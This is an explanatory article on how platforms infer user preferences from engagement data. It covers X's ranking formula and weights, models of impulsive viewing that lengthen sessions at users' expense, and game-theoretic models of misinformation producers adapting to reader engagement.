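# Inferring user preferences from engagement data when content producers adapt

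## What is engagement data supposed to show about what users want?

Engagement data are the records online platforms keep of what people do with the items they are shown, such as which links they click, which posts they like, share or comment on, and how many seconds they spend on a video. Social networks, video sites, news apps and online shops all collect these records, and most use them to decide what to show each person next. If someone clicks on gardening videos and scrolls past football, the platform infers that she wants gardening videos and shows her more. The accuracy of this inference depends partly on the user, who may click for reasons that have little to do with what she wants, and partly on the people who make the videos, who can see which ones draw clicks and change their work accordingly.

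### Users, platforms and producers

A platform here is the service that chooses which content each user sees. A producer is anyone who makes or publishes content and can change it in response to engagement, such as a newspaper, a professional video maker or a teenager with an account. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) treats users, platform and producers as one coupled system. The platform selects content for users and uses their reactions to update its predictions, while producers gradually move toward the formats and topics that have drawn engagement before.

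Users, platforms and producers each have different information. Before deciding whether to open an item, a user sees only features such as its headline, picture, name and number of likes. She sees the content only if she opens it, and she never sees the items the platform chose not to show her. The platform records what all its users do with all its items, often to the second, but not whether they were glad they spent the time. The producer usually sees only totals for his own items, but he knows how he made each one and whether its headline fits, which neither the user nor the platform knows at the moment of the click.

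A platform is useful as an intermediary between users and producers because nobody can look through everything on offer. *Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) describes the platform's service as inferring what people want and extending those preferences to the many items they have never considered. The platform also serves producers. An influencer wants as many viewers as possible, while most of those viewers would rather see something closer to their own interests, so a platform cannot fully satisfy both.

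### What the platform records

The main signals, with what each one leaves open, are these:

| Signal | What the platform records | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Click | The user opened the item or followed its link | Whether the item was what its headline or picture promised |
| Viewing time | How long the item stayed on screen, or the video played | Interest, puzzlement, or a phone lying on the table |
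| Like | One tap of approval | How much she liked it, and whether she was only being polite to a friend |
| Comment or reply | The user wrote something in response | Agreement or anger |
| Share, including reposts, quotes and copied links | The user passed the item on | Endorsement, mockery or warning, and whether she read it first |
| Follow | The user signed up for more from this producer | Which of the producer's items she wants more of |
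| "Not interested", mute, block, report | The user wants less of this, or has a complaint | Whether the trouble is the item, the topic or the producer |

Almost all engagement signals are by-products of using the service. Explicit ratings, such as four stars out of five for a film, played a larger part in early research on recommendation, but De Pasquale and colleagues note that most platforms now collect these implicit signals instead.

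A missing click is harder to interpret than a click. A user who did not click may have looked at the item and turned it down, or she may never have scrolled that far. De Pasquale and colleagues call the second possibility exposure bias. They also describe position bias, the extra attention that items at the top of a list get regardless of merit. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, found that the rate at which users liked or reposted a post depended strongly on its position in the feed. Some of that effect may reflect merit, since a decent ranking puts better posts nearer the top. But a platform that took the like rate at face value would credit the post for attention it got because of its position.

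### From predictions to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its ranking code than any other large platform, so it is the best example to work through. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines a version of the code that predates a larger release in August 2026. In that version, the platform builds a feed in four stages. It gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It then scores them, filters out posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and mixes the rest with advertisements. The filters matter a good deal in practice, but the scoring stage is the one that uses engagement data.

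To score items, the platform first estimates how likely each user is to take each possible action on each candidate item. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simple method that much later work builds on. The platform gives every user and every item a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100. For each pair of user and item, it multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. It tunes the numbers until the totals are high for pairs where the user did engage. People with overlapping histories end up with similar lists, so the platform can guess that one of them will enjoy a film that only the other has watched. Large platforms now use neural networks, but they still aim to predict engagement from past engagement.

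The platform then combines the predictions into one number:

score(u, i) = w₁ · P₁(u, i) + w₂ · P₂(u, i) + … + wₙ · Pₙ(u, i)

Here Pₖ(u, i) is the predicted probability that user u takes action k on item i, and wₖ is a weight that the platform chooses, positive for actions it treats as good signs and negative for those it treats as bad signs. X (2026) gives this formula in the description that accompanied its code in May, with fifteen predicted actions ranging from a like to a report. The platform ranks items in the feed by score, after some adjustments. X, for example, lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author.

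Outsiders long had to guess the weights. Twitter released its formula in 2023, the first major social media platform to do so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that in August 2026 X published its current weights and more of its code but withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Social Media Today lists the main weights: 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 1 for a repost, 0.5 for a like, −43 for "not interested" and −234 for a report.

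Suppose the user is a keen gardener and either of two posts could appear at the top of her feed. Post A explains how to prune an apple tree. Post B says that only fools prune apple trees. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are X's, limited to five actions.

| Action | Weight | Probability for A | Adds to A | Probability for B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
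| Reply | 5 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.001 | −0.043 | 0.002 | −0.086 |
| **Score** | | | **0.077** | | **0.179** |

Post B wins easily, because the gardener is ten times as likely to reply to it. If the platform cut the weight of a reply from 5 to 1, post A would score 0.061 and post B 0.019, and the order would flip even though her predicted behaviour had not changed. The platform can estimate from the data how likely she is to reply, but it needs some other basis for judging how strongly a reply indicates what she wants. Platforms revise that judgement. Bekavac and Mayer recount an analysis of the 2023 release in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. With the August 2026 weights, it counts ten times as much.

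*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, explains that these weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action. Social Media Today instead presents them as points per action, and a claim went round that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). That claim is wrong because the formula doesn't count reports. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report takes 0.023 off a score, less than half of what a one-in-ten chance of a like adds. Because a weight's size depends on how rare the action is, it is a poor guide to how much the platform thinks the action matters.

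The score then determines how many people see the item. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) models X's ranking by giving each post an audience proportional to its score, up to 50,000 exposures. Those people's reactions become data for the next round of predictions, so an item that starts with a low score gathers little evidence that could correct that score.

Outsiders can check only part of this, even for X. European Union law requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, but Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's older code depended on models, services or settings that X had not released.

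### Choice as evidence

Inferring that a user wanted something because she clicked on it relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. If a shopper takes a pear when an apple of the same price lies next to it, an economist can infer without asking her that she prefers the pear.

The assumption is reasonable under three conditions. The shopper has to know what her options are and what each will be like once she has it. She has to consider them all, since if she takes a pear without noticing the apple, we learn nothing about how much she likes apples. And she has to choose consistently, so that if she takes the pear over the apple today, she doesn't take the apple over the pear tomorrow when nothing else has changed. When these conditions hold, her choices follow a stable ranking of the options, and an observer can infer that ranking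 from them.

Some items in a feed meet these conditions better than others. When a user reacts to a joke or a photograph of a sunset, she has seen most of what matters about it, so her like is decent evidence that she enjoyed it. Much of the value of a news report or a piece of medical advice depends on whether it is true, which she can seldom judge from the feed. In both cases the platform wants to know user value, meaning how much better off she is, by her own considered judgement, for having seen the item. Revealed preference lets the platform treat engagement as a measurement of user value.

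Platforms have good reasons to rely on the assumption anyway. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Ziv Epstein, first author of a study of X's feeds, says that "Engagement is easy to measure". The data is collected automatically at almost no cost and is specific to each user, whereas a survey reaches a small sample occasionally. A more principled reason is that ranking by what users choose lets a company say it defers to them, when ranking by its own idea of what is good for them would invite the charge of paternalism. Wojtowicz and colleagues, who rely on inferred preferences themselves, also see a technical advantage, because one measure captures many motives, from curiosity to the wish to keep up with friends. They concede that such a measure leaves open how closely people's attention tracks their well-being.

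### Five properties of content

Disputes about feeds often go wrong because people use one word for several properties of an item. At least five of these need separate names.

Engagement means a user's recorded actions on an item or, when a platform ranks items, the predicted probability of those actions. Retention is whether users keep coming back over weeks or months. An item can raise or lower retention, but nobody can observe this effect for a single item. Platforms have to infer it from experiments, for instance by giving two random groups of users different feeds and comparing how many in each group are still active months later. Companies tend to care more about retention than about any particular click, and they use engagement largely because they can measure it sooner.

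Platforms measure an item's quality by outside standards, such as whether fact-checkers have upheld its claims, whether the headline matches the text, and whether the source has a good record. Theorists who model producers use "quality" more narrowly, to mean effort that raises both engagement and user value. Sensitivity is the degree to which content may offend or harm, as with nudity, abuse or hate speech. It differs from quality, since an accurate war photograph can be excellent but very hard to look at. Quality and sensitivity are properties of the item, while engagement, retention and stated preference also depend on the user.

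Stated preference is what users say when asked whether they want or value an item. A platform might ask under a post, "Do you want to see more like this?" The question is meant to get closer to user value than a click does, but users answer it in a second or two and may not know whether the post was true. These measures can conflict for the same item. A false health tip, for example, may draw many shares and sincere "yes" answers and contain nothing offensive, yet fail every fact-check and have an unknown effect on retention.

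### Where the inference can fail

Attention is the condition for revealed preference that a feed is least likely to meet. For example, a man might see the headline "City to ban wood stoves" and share it within four seconds, without noticing which site published it or opening the article, which reports that the council voted the ban down. He may also have forgotten that two stories he shared from the same site last month turned out to be wrong. This is partial attention, which means deciding whether to engage without fully checking the item, its source or what came of earlier choices. It can be reasonable, because a person who checked every item in a feed would get through very few. But the platform records his share exactly as it would record one from a neighbour who read the whole article and thought her friends should know about it.

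Wojtowicz and colleagues account for limited attention in their formula for the value of a feed by multiplying each item's value by a factor that shrinks further down the feed. Under one common choice of factor, the top item counts in full, the third counts for half and the seventh for a third. This reflects that users pay less attention to items lower on the page, but it doesn't account for a user who has an item right in front of him and still doesn't know what he is sharing.

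Inferring what users want from their engagement can go wrong in two ways. First, a user's choice may not express what they want, because they were only partly paying attention or because some content is tempting to continue even if they aren't glad of it. This can happen even with a fixed library of old films, whose producers can't adapt. Second, the producer may have designed the item to attract that choice, for example with a misleading headline. A platform might establish from last year's records that people who click on a certain sort of headline are usually pleased with what they find. Once producers learn that such headlines draw clicks, they can put them on anything, and last year's records no longer describe what people will find when they click.

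## Why can engagement mislead even when producers do not adapt?

Engagement data can mislead a platform even if its library is fixed, its headlines are honest and its owner wants only to make users better off, because people sometimes keep watching after they have stopped wanting to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that she loves chips and refills the bowl. She finishes it again and goes home wishing he had put it somewhere else. Refilling the bowl might have been right if it had held salad.

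They assume a well-meaning owner to show how much can go wrong merely because the owner has a mistaken theory of users. People often blame bad feeds on the profit motive, since a company that sells advertising gains from viewing that its users regret. But a volunteer would make the same mistake by writing a browser plug-in that re-ranked a user's feed by what she had spent the most time on.

### A user with two sets of preferences

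The model divides the user's decisions between an impulsive "system 1" and a deliberate "system 2". The names come from psychology, but Kleinberg and colleagues use them mainly as labels. Their model owes more to economists' work on people who give too much weight to the present. The user goes through a feed one item at a time, and four numbers describe her situation:

- **p, or moreishness**, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, she goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
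- **q, or span**, is the probability after each item that system 2 is still interested. Otherwise system 2 has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to it.
- **v** is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- **W** is the value of whatever else she could do in the time an item takes, such as sleeping or seeing a friend.

System 2 can end the session only after an item that doesn't appeal to system 1. It also decides whether the user opens the app at all, taking into account the time she is likely to lose to system 1. The model can therefore explain why someone avoids an app for weeks but stays all evening once she opens it.

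### The two phases of a session

In the first phase of a session, system 2 is still interested. Since its interest ends with probability 1−q after each item, this phase lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, just as getting a six takes six rolls of a die on average. The user gains v−W per item during this phase.

The second phase, the overrun, begins when system 2 has had enough. If the last item she wanted didn't appeal to system 1, she leaves at once and there is no overrun. If it did, she goes on to another item, and she keeps going until one fails to appeal. The overrun lasts p/(1−p) items on average, each of which costs her W and gives system 2 nothing. Adding the two phases together gives:

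expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected user value = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If the expected user value is negative, she doesn't visit, and both quantities are zero.

When p is zero there is no overrun. Longer sessions can then come only from a longer span, which also raises user value as long as v stays the same. An owner who relied on revealed preference would be right to treat longer sessions as a sign of happier users. Once p is above zero, the same observation has two possible explanations, as an example with v = 2 and W = 1 shows:

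| Content | p | q | Expected length | Expected user value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| Longer span | 0 | 13/14 | 14 | 14 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 10/11 | 0.9 | 20 | 0 |

Suppose the platform tests the more moreish content on some users and the longer-span content on others. Average session length rises from 10 items to 14 in both groups, so the platform can't tell from session length that the first group is worse off by 4 and the second is better off by 4.

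If the platform keeps raising p, sessions lengthen to 20 items, at which point user value is zero. Every test up to that point would have looked like an improvement. Any further rise makes a visit worse than staying away, so the user quits and her session length drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can change only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net value. They liken the sudden exit to going "cold turkey" and note that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

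The platform can raise p without any new items by changing the mixture it shows. A feed that takes half its items from a source with p = 0.8 and half from one with p = 0 behaves like a feed with p = 0.4, if the sources are otherwise alike. Its average overrun is two-thirds of an item. If the platform drops the second source, the average rises to four items. A ranking system that shows more celebrity gossip and fewer science videos because that lengthens sessions could therefore do this kind of harm even if the library never changes.

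### Two reasons engagement and user value diverge

Moreishness isn't always bad for users, since what appeals to impulse is often enjoyable on reflection too. Suppose v = 2 + p, while q stays at 0.9 and W at 1. As p rises from 0 to 0.68, user value climbs from 10 to about 14.7. After that the overrun grows faster than the items improve, and user value falls to zero at about p = 0.95, when sessions last nearly 30 items. Longer sessions therefore indicate higher user value only until p reaches 0.68, and session lengths alone don't reveal where that point is.

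Kleinberg and colleagues have a general theorem about this. Consider every combination of p, q and v that the platform could offer, and suppose the combination with the longest sessions is not the one with the highest user value. Then at least one of two things must be true of the combination with the longest sessions:

- It has higher moreishness.
- It has a longer span but a lower value per item.

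If the content with the longest sessions is no more moreish, its sessions can be longer only because its span is longer. If its items were also at least as valuable, it would have the higher user value, which contradicts the starting assumption. So its items must be less valuable.

The longer-span case doesn't need any impulsive behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. In the session example, content with p = 0, q = 13/14 and v = 1.5 produces sessions of 14 items and a user value of 7, against 10 items and a value of 10 at the starting point. The user is right to watch every one of those videos given what the platform offers her, but the platform could have offered her better material.

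There is also a case where maximising engagement works well. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item, little is lost. More exactly, suppose that p never exceeds α, that v always lies within β of some figure v₀, and that the best content for the user would give sessions of expected length L. The user value lost by maximising engagement is then at most

2βL + α(v₀+β)/(1−α)

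With α = 0.1, β = 0.05, v₀ = 2 and L = 10, the loss is at most about 1.2 out of a user value of roughly 10. With α = 0.8, the bound rises to 9.2, so it guarantees almost none of that value.

A platform that records only session lengths can't check whether these conditions hold. One remedy Kleinberg and colleagues consider is to survey users after their sessions and see how satisfaction varies with length. If satisfaction rises and then falls, the content is probably valuable but very moreish. But this comparison can mislead. For the more moreish content in the table, the model implies a user value of about 4.7 for sessions of 14 items and 15.8 for sessions of 30, because very long sessions are mostly ones in which system 2 stayed interested. A survey would show higher satisfaction after longer sessions, even though the change that lengthened the average session made users worse off. To detect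 the harm, the platform would have to compare satisfaction before and after the change.

### What return visits add

In the model, system 1 can prolong a visit but system 2 decides whether to make one, so visits should contain information that session length lacks. Suppose a second user has better things to do, so her W is 1.5. A visit is worth 5 to her at the starting point, −1 with the more moreish content and 7 with the longer-span content, so she stops coming only in the moreish case. Sessions average 14 items for everyone who still visits in both cases, but the number of visitors falls only when the platform has raised moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore treat long sessions combined with fewer visitors as a warning sign.

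In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) object that this makes visiting an all-or-nothing choice. A user visits as long as she expects to gain anything, so the platform may learn of the problem only after she has left for good. They instead assume that how often people visit depends on how past sessions went, and they base their inference method on this.

Return visits are also imperfect evidence, because people often open an app on impulse, for instance to check notifications. Agarwal and colleagues assume that such impulses fade faster than the effect of a useful session, which is plausible for a dull clip but less so for a daily habit. They leave out long-term addiction, where someone may keep returning regardless of how useful her sessions are. Visits can also begin without a decision to visit, as when a friend sends a video that plays inside the message. So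 although a fall in visits is fairly good evidence that something is wrong, steady visits are weaker evidence that all is well.

### Whose preferences count

All the values so far are values to system 2. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly take system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones and treat system 1 as an obstacle to them. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) separates the descriptive claim that people act on a weighted mixture of long-run and short-run utility from the normative choice to count only the long-run part as welfare.

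The result depends heavily on that choice. In the more moreish session, the user watches an average of four items that system 2 doesn't want, and the model assigns no value to her enjoyment of them. Suppose her enjoyment of each is worth 1, the same as W. The overrun then leaves her no worse off, and the session is worth 10 instead of 6. If her enjoyment of each is worth 2, the session is worth 14, as much as the longer-span session, and the platform's error disappears without any change in anyone's behaviour.

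The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue against counting only the reflective side. They criticize the practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and then reconstructing what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They say this pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained the psychology of the agent inside.

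In a field experiment, Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than workers who chose just after lunch, even when delivery was at the same time of day. The time of choosing seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so the choices are inconsistent, but the inconsistency doesn't tell us whether the healthy or unhealthy snack is the right choice. Similarly, if a woman watches another video at eleven at night and regrets it at breakfast, her regret doesn't settle whether she should have watched it, because she also enjoyed it.

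Asking her which judgement is correct may not settle the question, because people's answers about their own happiness depend on what they are thinking about when asked. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that algorithms trained on behaviour fail to reflect preferences when psychological biases affect decisions. Infante and colleagues would ask how anyone can identify the preferences that these biases supposedly hide.

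They do accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. A household that pays more than it needs to for the same electricity has made one, since nobody prefers to pay more. The long series of instructional videos is similar, because someone who wants to fix a tap would rather learn how in five minutes than in fifty. Their objection therefore applies mainly to the half of the theorem about moreishness, and much less to the half about longer span and lower value.

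*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that the reconstructed preferences don't require an inner rational agent. It relies on structural rationality, roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together, whereas Infante and colleagues look for an agent who reasons correctly. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to a choice between two principles. One holds that what is good for a person shouldn't vary with irrelevant features of the context, and the other is consumer sovereignty, roughly the idea that consumers' own choices are authoritative.

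As a standard of welfare, system 2 fits the usual meaning of user value, which is a person's considered judgement. Someone who gives more weight to pleasure in the moment will find fewer cases where engagement misleads. Under either view, a platform has a practical reason to attend to system 2. If the model describes people correctly, system 2 decides whether they come back, and a company that ignores it will eventually lose them.

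### What the simplifications leave out

The model treats every item in a session as an independent draw from the same pool. Kleinberg and colleagues defend this by arguing that a session uses up only a small part of what a platform offers. But feeds put the highest-scoring items first, and people tire. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models the user's interest as declining during extended use, since otherwise engagement would grow forever on a platform with good recommendations. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyze a version in which each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. The user then plans a stopping point, which moves earlier in steps as moreishness rises. Session length rises between the steps and drops at each one, so the platform would see some setbacks before the user quit altogether.

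Many platforms offer a choice of items rather than a single stream. If each suggestion has a one-in-five chance of appealing to system 1, the chance that at least one of five will appeal is 67%. Kleinberg and colleagues find that the number of suggestions that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number best for users, although they construct an exception.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models which item a user picks. Each item has an enrichment value, for what the user really wants to get from it, and a temptation value, for its immediate appeal. The user picks the item with the highest weighted average of the two. Suppose she puts 40% of the weight on enrichment. A documentary with enrichment 8 and temptation 2 scores 4.4, while a reality show with enrichment 3 and temptation 9 scores 6.6, so she watches the show.

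This model doesn't depend on any view about inner selves, and it also shows the opposite error, in which people engage little with something they value highly. One of its authors once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. The rental company's records would have suggested a lack of interest. The model fits YouTube and Netflix better than X, where people take in most posts as soon as they see them.

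The user in the original model also does not try to train the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies users who do. Suppose someone wants calm music while she works, but songs by a favourite singer keep her listening four times as long. A platform that maximises listening time will keep playing the singer unless she turns those songs down more than three times out of four, and each time she does, she misses a song she would have enjoyed. Shirali shows that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the platform's objective prevails for the rest.

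The formula also omits habit. Moreishness affects one session, whereas an addiction changes what a person gets from later sessions and from life without them. Suppose heavy use has weakened the user's friendships, so that W falls from 1 to 0.8. At p = 10/11, the value of a visit then rises from 0 to 4. The formula counts this as a gain, even though she has more reason to visit only because her alternatives have got worse.

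Finally, the user has to know roughly what a visit will be worth to her. Kleinberg and colleagues don't require her to know p, q and v separately, but she must estimate the total correctly to quit at the right point. If she believes that items are worth 2.5 on average when they are really worth 2, she will tolerate a moreishness of up to 15/16. At that level, she keeps coming back even though each session lasts 25 items and leaves her worse off by 5. Her return visits are then as misleading as her session lengths. New users may easily make this mistake, as may anyone who forgets how earlier visits turned out. Producers who choose p and q on purpose would have reason to encourage this mistake.

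## How can producers get readers to engage with what they do not want?

A reader who wants true stories may still engage with false ones if she can't tell which producers publish them, or if a producer changes what he publishes once she starts engaging. Hiding among honest producers works even for a single headline. Changing the mix of true and false stories requires repeated interactions with readers, but it can get a producer's false stories more engagement than his true ones, even when readers find the false ones no more attractive.

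### Honest and dishonest publishers

Suppose every headline has an appeal s, which is what the story would be worth to a reader if it were true. A false story is worth nothing to her. Honest publishers print the true stories they have, so their headlines range from dull to fascinating. Dishonest publishers want as many clicks as possible, and because they make their stories up, they can choose any appeal.

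The reader sees the headline but doesn't know which sort of publisher wrote it. She clicks if she expects the story to be worth more than whatever else she could do at that moment. Her alternatives vary, so her chance of clicking rises smoothly with the value she expects:

expected value = s × P(true | s)

If readers believed everything, dishonest publishers would all write the most fascinating headlines they could. Readers would learn to distrust such headlines and click on them less, and a dishonest publisher would then do better with something a little more modest. The adjustment stops when no dishonest publisher can gain by changing his headline. At that point, every level of appeal that dishonest publishers use must earn the same click rate, and so must have the same expected value. Call that value k. Wherever there are false headlines, then,

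s × P(true | s) = k, and so P(true | s) = k/s

A probability can't exceed 1, so false headlines appear only where s is above the threshold k, and all headlines below it are true. False headlines appear at every level above k where honest publishers have headlines. If one of these levels had no false headlines, readers would trust the headlines there and click on them more than on any others, which would attract dishonest publishers. At twice the threshold, half of the headlines are true, and at four times the threshold, a quarter are.

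The threshold depends on how many false headlines there are. If a fraction k/s of headlines at appeal s are true, there are (s−k)/k false ones for every true one. Adding these up over all the true headlines above k has to give the total number of false headlines. For example, suppose true headlines range evenly in appeal from 0 to 10 and there is one false headline for every four true ones. Then k is 5. If the reader's alternatives also range evenly in value from 0 to 10, her behaviour looks like this:

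| Appeal of headline | Probability it is true | Click rate | Click rate if no headlines were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 83% | 50% | 60% |
| 8 | 63% | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In this example, a fifth of all headlines are false, but among headlines with the top click rate, a third are false. A platform that showed only those headlines would therefore show a larger share of false ones than a platform that picked headlines at random.

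The readers in this model know how often headlines of each kind turn out to be false, and they discount them by exactly the right amount. Their clicks carry some information about user value, since a headline with the top click rate is worth 5 on average and the others are worth less. But the click rate can't distinguish a story worth 10 from one worth nothing. If the platform removed the false headlines, the remaining headlines above the threshold would give the reader an average of about 2.9 more than her alternatives, up from 1.25.

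The result depends on readers not recognising publishers. A reader who knows which newspaper wrote a headline, and remembers how its last ten headlines turned out, can distrust that newspaper without distrusting others. A dishonest publisher with a reputation to lose therefore needs a different approach.

### The misinformation game

Stewart, Arechar and colleagues (2024) model repeated interactions between a producer and a reader in *The distorting effects of producer strategies*. Most earlier research had examined which readers fall for false news and why, as MIT Sloan (2024) noted when announcing the paper, and had left out what producers do.

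In each round, the producer publishes a true or a false story, and the reader either engages with it or ignores it. If she ignores it, neither of them gets anything. Engaging with a true story gives her πₜ, and engaging with a false one gives her π_f. For a reader who wants the truth, πₜ is positive and π_f is negative, for example 2 and −1. A misinformation producer benefits only when the reader engages with a false story, and a mainstream producer only when she engages with a true one. A third type of producer benefits equally from engagement with either.

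In the model, false stories are no more novel, emotional or otherwise attractive than true ones, so if they draw more engagement, there must be another reason.

The producer follows a feedback strategy, meaning a rule for choosing the next story by how much engagement the last one received. In its simplest form, with e as the share of the targeted readers who engaged with the last story, the rule is:

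- P(next story is true) = α + γe, if the last story was true
- P(next story is true) = β + θe, if the last story was false

The numbers α and β set how accurate the producer is when nobody engages, and γ and θ set how he reacts to engagement. If γ and θ are both negative, he publishes more false stories as engagement rises. If both are zero, he ignores engagement.

The reader can pay three kinds of attention:

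- **Attention to accuracy (a₀)** is the probability that she can tell whether the current story is true. If she can, she engages with a true story and ignores a false one.
- **Attention to past experience (a₁)** is the probability that, when she can't tell, she goes by what happened last time, meaning whether she engaged and whether that story was true. Otherwise she engages out of habit, with a fixed probability p₀.
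- **Attention to payoff (σ)** is how carefully she revises these habits. She now and then tries a slightly different habit, compares what the two bring her, and keeps the new one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−σ × gain)).

Suppose a new habit would bring a reader 0.3 more per story. With σ = 1, she adopts it 57% of the time, but she would also adopt a habit that brought her 0.3 less 43% of the time. With σ = 100, she almost always makes the right choice. A reader with low σ does prefer true stories, but she often adopts worse habits because she barely notices what they bring her.

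### A worked illustration

The following numbers are invented to show the mechanism. A producer publishes a false story with probability 0.2 + 0.6 times the engagement rate. His reader can't tell true stories from false ones. She spends half her time in a mood where she engages with 10% of stories and half in a mood where she engages with 90%, and each mood lasts for many stories. Over 1,000 stories, the averages are:

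| Reader's mood | False stories | Engaged with | True stories | Engaged with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engages with 10% | 130 | 13 | 370 | 37 |
| Engages with 90% | 370 | 333 | 130 | 117 |
| **Total** | **500** | **346 (69%)** | **500** | **154 (31%)** |

The reader never favoured false stories; in each mood, she engaged with true and false ones at the same rate. But false stories drew engagement more than twice as often overall, because the producer published most of them while she was engaging with nearly everything.

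The result depends on both the producer and the reader varying their behavior. If the producer had published false stories at a steady 50%, the reader would have engaged with each kind of story 50% of the time. The same would have happened if she had engaged at a steady 50%, however strongly he reacted to her.

Her swings between moods leave her worse off than a steady rate of engagement would. With payoffs of 2 and −1, she gains about 0.12 per story in the low mood and loses about 0.20 in the high one, whereas engaging with a steady 39% of stories, the best rate for her, would bring her 0.27. If she could choose only between the two moods and had σ = 1, she would spend 58% of her time in the low one, and false stories would still lead by 64% to 26%. With σ = 100, she would stay in the low mood and the gap would disappear.

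Stewart and colleagues give an example with 100 readers in which the producer follows a much sharper rule. He publishes true stories until more than half the readers engage, then false ones until fewer than a quarter do, and then returns to true stories to win readers over again.

### What a producer can enforce

A producer who uses such a rule ties his false output to the reader's engagement, and nothing she does can undo the tie. Let F be the share of all stories that are false, Fₑ the share that are false and engaged with, and Tₑ the share that are true and engaged with. In the long run, the share of true stories settles down, so it must equal the share that the producer's rule generates from the round before:

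1 − F = α(1 − F) + γTₑ + βF + θFₑ

Solving for F gives the relation that the producer enforces:

F = [(1 − α) − θFₑ − γTₑ] / (1 − α + β)

The derivation doesn't use the reader's reasons for engaging, so the relation holds whether she prefers true stories or false ones. Stewart, Arechar and colleagues (2022) show in the supplement to the preprint of *The distorting effects of producer strategies* that it holds even if she remembers every story the producer has published. In the worked example, α and β are both 0.8 and γ and θ are both −0.6, so the producer's false share is F = 0.2 + 0.6(Fₑ + Tₑ). The reader can decide how much to engage, but if the share of his stories she engages with rises by ten percentage points, his false share will rise by six.

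The idea comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that, when the game repeats, one player can choose a strategy that forces a fixed relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other does. An extortionist chooses a relation under which his own payoff rises more than his opponent's whenever the two improve.

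Stewart and colleagues call a misinformation strategy extortionate if the share of stories that are false always exceeds the share the reader engages with. They use one example repeatedly:

| Last story | Reader's response | Chance that the next story is true |
|---|---|---|
| True | Ignored it | 100% |
| True | Engaged | 10% |
| False | Ignored it | 10% |
| False | Engaged | 0% |

Putting these numbers into the relation gives F = Fₑ + 9Tₑ. For every true story the reader engages with, the producer can publish nine false ones that she ignores, in addition to the false ones she engages with. If she engages with a random 10% of the stories she sees, half of all those she sees will be false. The false share rises to 90% at 50% engagement and to about 99% at 90% engagement.

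The reader can stop engaging and get zero, so a producer who faces a perfectly rational reader has to make engaging benefit her overall. If a true story is worth 2 to her and a false one is worth -1, she benefits from engaging only when more than a third of his stories are true. This is one explanation for why misinformation sites publish a good deal of accurate news. Careless readers also need some true stories to draw them back, so the model predicts a mixture of true and false stories for both types of reader.

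### Which strategies succeed

A relation that a producer could enforce matters little if nothing would lead the producer to it. To see which strategies work, Stewart and colleagues randomly drew 100 million strategies with feedback and 100 million without. They paired each with a reader who wanted the truth but was inattentive. They counted a misinformation strategy as successful if most of its stories were false and its engagement per false story was in the top tenth. They defined success for accurate producers in the same way, using true stories.

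Every successful misinformation strategy with feedback raised false output as engagement rose. In 72% of them the rise was steep, in the sense that the share of false stories was at least as large as the share of stories the reader engaged with. Successful accurate strategies did the reverse, and 56% of them raised true output just as steeply. The preprint reports the engagement that the two groups received:

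| | Successful accurate producers | Successful misinformation producers |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement per true story | 67% | 33% |
| Engagement per false story | 35% | 65% |
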